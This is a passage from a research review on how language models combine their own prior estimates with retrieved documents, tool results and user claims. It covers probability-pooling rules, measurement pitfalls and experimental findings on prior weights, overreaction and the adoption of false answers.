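Tammet and colleagues also measured how much worse the estimates are with the wrong rule. They simulated situations, which they call "worlds", where one rule gives exactly the right probability, then applied the other rules to the same reports.

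Their measure is the logarithmic score, which they explain as a bet at even odds. A bettor with $100 who gives an event a probability of 0.80 puts $80 on it and $20 against it. They end up with $160 if it happens and $40 if it doesn't. One bit of growth means doubling the money. The cost of a rule is how much more slowly its money grows, per question, than that of a bettor who knows the right probability:

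| World | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reports describe two readings of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| The reports rest on independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The evidence is independent, but both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Averaging independent reports instead of multiplying their odds loses 0.089 bits per question. At that rate, someone who averages has 54% as much money after ten questions as someone who multiplies, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. Multiplying also loses 0.056 bits if the sources share a prior of 0.30 and nobody divides it out.

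In this table, the logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss, so it is a cautious choice when you don't know which world you are in. The exact losses depend on the simulated reports, though, and three worlds don't cover every situation. In a further simulation, two sources shared one observation and each had one of its own. The best single weight for both sources' log-odds was 0.6, but using it still lost 0.044 bits because the right correction varied with what the observations showed.

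It can also be hard to identify a rule from scores alone. In the table, the linear and logarithmic pools differ by only 0.002 bits on ambiguous questions.

Decisions at other thresholds separate the rules better than decisions at 0.50. Tammet and colleagues consider a system that sends an answer for human review when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss that review would prevent. With independent evidence and a review cost of 20% of that loss, the linear pool's avoidable expense is 0.182 per answer, compared with a minimum of 0.165. At 50%, the linear pool matches the minimum. The Brier score in effect weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near zero and one. A developer whose assistant acts only when it is nearly certain should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, after capping probabilities of exactly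 zero or one, which would otherwise receive an infinite penalty when wrong.

### How elicitation can mislead

All of these tests depend on the initial estimate, which is easy to measure badly.

#### A prior that has seen the page

Asking for a model's prior opinion and its final answer in one prompt is convenient, but the model then gives its prior opinion with the page in its context. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use a prompt of this kind to expose conflicts. They ask the model for the answer the page implies, then for its own answer, and then for a comparison. They acknowledge that the model's own answer isn't a context-free estimate.

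Asking a model for its own estimate while the retrieved text is visible is acceptable for spotting conflicts but not for measuring weights. Suppose a model would give the tram line a probability of 0.30 unaided and 0.63 after reading an announcement. If seeing the announcement leads it to report 0.50 as its own estimate, its odds appear to have risen by a factor of 1.7 instead of 4, which makes the announcement look much less influential than it was. Separate sessions prevent this. Imran and colleagues use them, as do Kawada and Kellis.

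#### Noise in the initial estimate

Random error in the initial estimate makes the prior weight look too small. The measured slope is the true slope multiplied by

variance of the true estimates ÷ (variance of the true estimates + variance of the error)

Suppose a model's true log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions and the measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 1. The error multiplies the measured slope by 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, so a perfect Bayesian would appear to have a prior weight of 0.69, close to the 0.68 in the experiment on people. A slope of this size is therefore weak evidence of neglect unless the researcher knows how noisy the measurements were, though this doesn't show that noise explains the human result. The same error also distorts the martingale test by making high initial estimates seem to fall and low ones seem to rise.

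One remedy is to measure the initial estimate twice in separate sessions. The slope of one measurement on the other estimates the factor, and dividing the prior weight by it removes the bias. This corrects only errors that differ between sessions. If the wording of the question pushes every answer in the same direction, the two measurements will agree and still be wrong, so it helps to vary the wording.

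Kawada and Kellis avoid sampling noise by calculating the exact probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities. They do need samples to measure how well a model answers a question unaided, so they draw 48 and split them in half. They use one half to decide whether to include the question in the study and the other to measure the model's unaided performance. Without the split, questions on which the model had been lucky would enter the study with inflated scores.

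Answers near the ends of the scale cause another distortion. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* limits probabilities to between 0.5% and 99.5% before taking log-odds. This is reasonable when only a few answers are extreme, but when most are, the limits determine the slope. A better approach is to choose evidence that puts the right answer well inside the scale.

#### Stated and token probabilities

The researcher should use the same kind of probability before and after the evidence. Suppose a model's token log-odds follow Bayes' rule exactly, and its stated log-odds are always twice its token log-odds. If the researcher measures the initial estimate from tokens and the final one from stated confidence, the model will appear to give its prior a weight of 2. If both are stated, the prior weight is correctly 1, but the evidence weight is 2, because the stated log-odds are doubled and the known likelihood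 ratio is not.

*Represented but misread* (2026) found that base models, which have had no post-training, put only about half of their token probability on the two answer words. Treating the odds between those words as the model's opinion is therefore an idealization.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, show how much the choice of measure can matter. They told nine open models about a coin, either by listing its past tosses or by giving a figure such as the number of heads. In the three smallest models, stated estimates hardly followed a list of 64 tosses (slopes of 0.02 to 0.32) but mostly followed a figure given to the model. The next-token probabilities of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the list (slope 0.74) but hardly followed a rate reported by another source (slope 0.01). A researcher using only one of the two measures would have concluded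 that one kind of evidence had little or no effect on the model.

Li and colleagues also measure how firmly a model holds an estimate. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.50. After one more head, the first should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. The researchers therefore add new tosses and compare how much of the old estimate remains with how far the new tosses move it:

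weight of the old estimate = number of new tosses × (slope on the old proportion ÷ slope on the new proportion)

For a Bayesian, the ratio of the two slopes equals the number of old tosses. If a measure shrinks all of a model's answers toward 0.50, both slopes shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays correct.

By this measure, 64 old tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the models received them as a list, and 9 to 151 when they received only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was 58 to 67 in both cases.

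## How current models weigh their own estimate against retrieved claims

Early studies seemed to disagree about whether language models rely on what they learned in training or on the text they are given. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models fluent false passages, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. A passage with one swapped name still describes the original person, so the error is easier to spot. ClashEval, also from 2024, is among the studies showing that a model's confidence in its own answer matters too, and more recent experiments measure how much.

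### Prior weights in arithmetic

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models, measuring each model's answer probabilities before and after a tool or a user proposed an answer. The results fit a simple formula:

final probability ∝ (internal probability)^(prior weight) × push

The formula applies the push only to the proposed answer, so it is only approximate for the other answers, which in practice also receive some of the push. For a Bayesian, the prior has a weight of one and the push is the likelihood ratio.

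In the calculator example, suppose a model favors the right answer, 127, over 137 by 10 to 1. The calculator then reports 137, which multiplies the odds for 137 by 5. A Bayesian still favors 127 by 2 to 1. A model with a prior weight of 0.3 first reduces its 10-to-1 odds to 10^0.3, or about 2 to 1, so after the same report it favors 137 by about 2.5 to 1.

In arithmetic, all nine models tested had prior weights between 0.20 and 0.65:

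| Model | All messages | Tool result | User's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

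The weights varied as much between tasks as between models. Across 51 combinations of model and non-arithmetic task, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Llama-3.3-70B's weight was only 0.17 on logic puzzles.

The pushes were also very large. If a calculator is right 99.9% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers, its report has a likelihood ratio of about a million, or 13.8 on the log scale. The typical push from a tool result was larger in all nine models, at 16 to 36 on the same scale. Part of this may be general overconfidence rather than trust in tools, because token probabilities are often extreme.

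#### Labels and order

A Bayesian who considers a calculator more reliable than a user should treat its reports as stronger evidence, but should still give their own prior a weight of one. Labeling a claim as a tool result made the models treat it as stronger evidence, but it also reduced the weight they gave their prior. With a tool result, Gemma-4-E4B's initial preference between the proposed answer and the right one had no effect.

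The name of the tool hardly mattered, but users were a median of 18 percentage points more persuasive when they wrote that their calculator showed a number than when they wrote that they believed it was the answer. Neither wording proves where the number came from, so anyone who can write text into the prompt can gain this extra influence by mentioning a calculator. For Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, however, the tool label's effect turned negative once the analysis included word problems, linear equations and logic puzzles.

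Two messages together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. When one message's push was 4 units stronger than the other's on the log scale, placing it last instead of first raised the final log-odds of its answer by 0.3 to 1.8.

### The pull of familiar errors

For each question, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer a model gave most often when it worked alone. They then compared how often the model adopted that answer with how often it adopted other wrong answers of similar size. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the others 7% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99% and 63%.

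The damage a tool does therefore depends on whether its errors match Gemma's, as well as on how often it is wrong. If a tool is wrong on 5% of calls and its errors are unrelated to Gemma's, about 0.3% of all calls end with Gemma repeating a wrong result. If the tool makes the same mistakes as Gemma, the figure is 3.3%. A test that replaces correct tool results with arbitrary wrong numbers will miss most of this risk.

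Some of this pattern is sound reasoning. A Bayesian is also easier to persuade of an answer that already seemed plausible, and the prior affects a Bayesian more than it affects these models. The mistake is to give a source the same weight when it is likely to share the model's errors. As in the museum example, a report is weaker evidence when the source is likely to give that answer by mistake.

### When a source helps and when it harms

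The same source can make a weak model better and a strong model worse. Kawada and Kellis express this as the lowest reliability at which consulting a source improves accuracy:

minimum reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong answer) ÷ (accuracy after a right answer − accuracy after a wrong answer)

Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time alone, 90% after seeing a right answer and 10% after seeing a wrong one. A source improves its accuracy if the source is right more than 12.5% of the time. For a strong model whose corresponding rates are 76%, 95% and 22%, the source must be right more than about 74% of the time. A source that is right 60% of the time would raise the weak model's accuracy from 20% to 58% and lower the strong model's from 76% to 66%.

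Wrong answers can hurt a strong model more because they can replace right ones. In the experiments, a slightly wrong answer reduced accuracy from 76% to 22% on questions that models usually got right alone, and from 100% to 41% on those they always got right. On questions that were almost impossible for them, a slightly wrong answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it indicated roughly what the right answer was.

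A Bayesian with an accurate model of the source never expects to lose accuracy by consulting it. If the Bayesian is confident enough, a doubtful report doesn't change the answer. A model that gives its prior a low weight loses much of that protection. If its own answer leads the proposed answer by 8 on the log scale and its prior has a weight of 0.3, a retrieved claim that adds 2.4 in favor of the proposed answer cancels the lead.

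Strong models still have reason to consult sources. All nine models were more accurate when they always consulted a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise slightly wrong than when they never consulted it. Compared with consulting it only on questions where it helped, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

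### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

A model that can recognize a wrong answer may still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis tested this with logic puzzles that ask for a set of true/false values satisfying a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. When they proposed solutions that broke at least one condition, all twelve models adopted them 93% to 100% of the time.

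In separate sessions, the researchers let the models work through the conditions before judging the same proposals. Eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of the proposals, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. The models then adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted all 2,287 proposals after rejecting all of them.

These rejection rates overstate how well the models can check, because every proposal in this test was wrong and a model that always replied "invalid" would score 100%. When the models judged individual conditions, some satisfied and some not, eleven scored between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most could therefore do at least part of the check.

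The comparison also involves different amounts of work. On physics and biology problems, ten of the twelve models typically wrote at most 33 tokens before answering, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B typically wrote more. It adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to reply briefly. When it had room to work, it adopted them 45% of the time in the third of cases where it worked least and 21% of the time in the third where it worked most. The gap was smallest on the easiest check, whether one DNA sequence is the reverse complement of another.

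On linear equations, a disagreement sometimes left Ministral-8B without an answer. In 65% of trials where a user proposed the solution, the model kept calculating until it reached its 2,048-token limit. This almost never happened when the solution came from a tool.

#### Information that doesn't affect the answer

In arithmetic, a model can often reject a proposed answer by checking its last digit. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the last digit was correct, and it was more accurate for Llama-3.1-8B than for Gemma-4-E4B. But when the researchers strengthened or weakened this signal, only Gemma's answers changed, so Llama was not using the information.

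Asking a model after it answers whether a proposed answer was right does not replace checking that answer. Before answering, Llama labeled the proposed number correct on 58 of 60 questions. After answering, it labeled the number correct on 29, close to the 28 on which it had just given that number as its own answer. When the researchers altered its internal activity so that it adopted none of the numbers, it labeled all 60 incorrect. An assistant should therefore check a retrieved answer before committing to one, and the system has to ensure that the result of the check affects the final answer.

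### Noise and overconfidence in the measured prior

Low prior weights may partly reflect how the researchers measured the prior. They calculated each probability exactly, so there was no sampling noise, but the probability of an immediate answer may be an imperfect measure of what the model believes. In a comparison with sampled answers, this measure had a loading of 0.38 to 0.58 on the tendency both are meant to capture, where 1 would be a perfect match. If measurement error shrank Gemma-4-31B's prior weight by a factor equal to its loading of 0.58, its measured weight of 0.51 would imply a true weight of 0.51/0.58, or 0.88.

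Overconfidence is another possibility, because an overconfident model should discount its own log-odds. The models were often confidently wrong. On 77% to 96% of the questions where a model had a stable favorite error, it gave that error a higher probability than the right answer.

Neither explanation accounts for the difference between tool results and user messages. The initial measurement is the same in both cases, so noise or overconfidence should shrink both weights by the same factor. Even if the true weight for user messages were 1 in every model, the weight for tool results would still be only 0 to 0.75. The evidence that models discard part of their prior when a claim comes from a tool is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular weight.

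A model's prior weight can also change with the questions. Qwen3-32B's was 0.38 in the main analysis but 0.09 in another analysis of 300 questions. Within each family in the table, larger models have higher weights, but this instability is a reason not to assume the trend extends to the largest models.

### How much evidence lies behind a belief

A prior weight describes how a model treats its initial estimate as a whole, but not whether the model tracks how much evidence supports that estimate. Li and colleagues designed their coin-toss experiments to test whether models do this tracking.

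One test paired cases where a model gave almost the same estimate whether it read a list of 64 tosses or only the totals. The same 16 tosses were then added to both cases. A Bayesian would change both estimates equally. In four of six models, the estimate based on totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on totals. Qwen3-32B was the only model whose two estimates moved alike, and only when the question was about the next toss.

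The wording of the question also changed how firmly a model held its estimate. The table shows how many new tosses the 64 old ones counted for, which should be 64 in every case.

| Model | List, expected heads in next 100 | Totals, expected heads in next 100 | List, chance of heads next | Totals, chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
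| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Suppose 32 of the 64 old tosses and 12 of the 16 new ones were heads. If the old tosses get a weight of 64, the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.55. With a weight of 9 it rises to 0.66, and with a weight of 151 it rises only to 0.52. The weights the largest models used were no closer to 64 than those the smallest models used.

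Li and colleagues suggest that these models keep no running count of their evidence but recalculate their estimate from the text in their context each time they answer, so the form of that text determines how much weight they give the estimate. The results with reasoning support this. Writing out the counts brought the weights close to 64, and when a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

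An assistant that summarizes old research to save space therefore needs to keep counts, not only percentages. If its notes say that a news site was right on 48 of 64 claims, it can update that record after checking more claims, provided it actually calculates with the counts. It can't do this from "right 75% of the time" because that leaves out how many claims were checked.

#### A stated probability

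The same experiments included a report of the kind the pooling rules require. The prompt described a source whose earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time and which now gave a probability of heads. The researchers then added 16 tosses.

The right estimate depends on how well the tosses fit the report. Suppose a source reports a 0.75 chance of heads, and the report is 95% likely to be right and uninformative if wrong. If 12 of the 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the report is right rises to 99%, and the estimate should be 0.75. If only 4 are heads, that probability falls to 1%, and the estimate should be 0.28. A Bayesian therefore discounts the report slightly at first and abandons it once the evidence clearly contradicts it.

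Only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept the stated probability whatever the tosses showed. The other five models revised their estimates, but gave the report as much weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. When asked about the next toss instead, Llama also revised its estimate, and the other models gave the report 3 to 29 times less weight. None of the pooling rules allows a report's influence to depend on which of two equivalent questions the user asks.

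### Documents that contradict known facts

Leading developers don't usually publish the token probabilities needed to measure prior weights this way, but anyone can count how often a model changes its answer. Jeripity Venkata counted these changes on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The study used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was.

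Sometimes the model saw the document straight away. In other conversations, it had already answered the question before the user wrote that a new source disagreed. A further test on 100 of the questions told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. These are the shares of false answers each model adopted:

| Model | Document straight away | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
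|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

A high rate of adopting the document's answer isn't always a mistake. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%, so the document's answer often didn't replace a correct one. A user who supplies a document and asks a question may also want to know what the document says. When instructed to answer only from the document, the models adopted its answer essentially every time, which was correct for that request.

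Most models resisted the document more when they had answered the question first, especially on well-known subjects. This effect is harder to justify, because a model's earlier answer only repeats its internal estimate and should add no evidence. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said before had little effect, and it still adopted 98% of the false answers. This fell to 84% when its answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier turn. The prompt with the earlier turn also warned that the new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole difference.

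When a model answers before reading retrieved claims, it gives its own estimate more weight, which could help if it otherwise gives that estimate too little. But this also makes the model more likely to keep its answer whether or not it is right, and it works best on subjects the model already knows. An assistant that drafts an answer before searching should therefore be careful about treating the draft as a second source.

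### Overreaction to single results

Real evidence rarely comes with a stated strength. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used 96,000 biological hypotheses to test how models judge evidence. A hypothesis might be that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result that settles the question, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true.

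Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. When one true and one false hypothesis were picked at random, Claude Opus 5 had given the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.50, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The researchers had selected the hypotheses so that half were true, but the original data were less evenly balanced, so a low starting estimate may be sensible in ordinary biology. Telling the models to start from 0.50 improved their calibration somewhat but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

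The researchers also revealed the results one at a time and compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change the outcomes justified. A slope of one means the changes were the right size on average, and a slope below one means they were too large. All the models had slopes below one, and the lowest was 0.13, for an open Qwen3 model that answered without reasoning. When that model moved from 0.50 to 0.80, the outcomes justified a move to only about 0.55. A version of Qwen3 trained to give accurate probabilities had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two Qwen3 models.

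Random variation in the stated probabilities may explain part of this. If a model gives 0.60 in one session and 0.70 in the next for no good reason, the change counts as an update that the outcomes don't justify. The effect on someone acting on those numbers is still the same as that of overreaction.

Training to improve the final probabilities didn't always fix the updates. Igoe and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3 that had the best Brier score, 0.177, but its slope was only 0.41. A developer who wants an assistant to weigh individual pages correctly has to test that separately from the accuracy of its final answers.

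### Why the results differ

Whether a model gives context too much or too little weight depends partly on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted 99% of false answers with one prompt and 8% with another. On the GRACE benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B could reply that the information was insufficient, and it mostly declined to answer when the context was wrong. Without that option, it would have had to choose between its own answer and the one in the context.

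Whether a model overreacts to evidence also depends on how strong the evidence is. The smaller models that Li and colleagues tested gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64, so the same model gave weak evidence too much weight and strong evidence too little. An experiment that uses only weak evidence will therefore show overreaction, and one that uses only strong evidence may show underreaction.

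Order effects also differ between the arithmetic and biology tasks, so no single correction would suit both. Later messages counted for more in the arithmetic experiments. In the biology experiments, Igoe and colleagues found that earlier results had somewhat more influence, although reasoning reduced the difference.

The results for open models may not apply to leading assistants, mainly because of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as worth close to 64 whether they were listed or given as totals, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. When Shao and colleagues stated the prior, the reliability and the correlation in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined them almost perfectly.

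In the biology experiments, however, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still overreacted when reasoning at high effort, because they had to judge how much each result mattered. Most retrieved pages are more like those results than like a list of coin tosses. The arithmetic prior weights come from open models, and a leading assistant may have different ones. Its developer can measure the assistant's weights directly from its token probabilities, using questions and sources like those in ordinary use.
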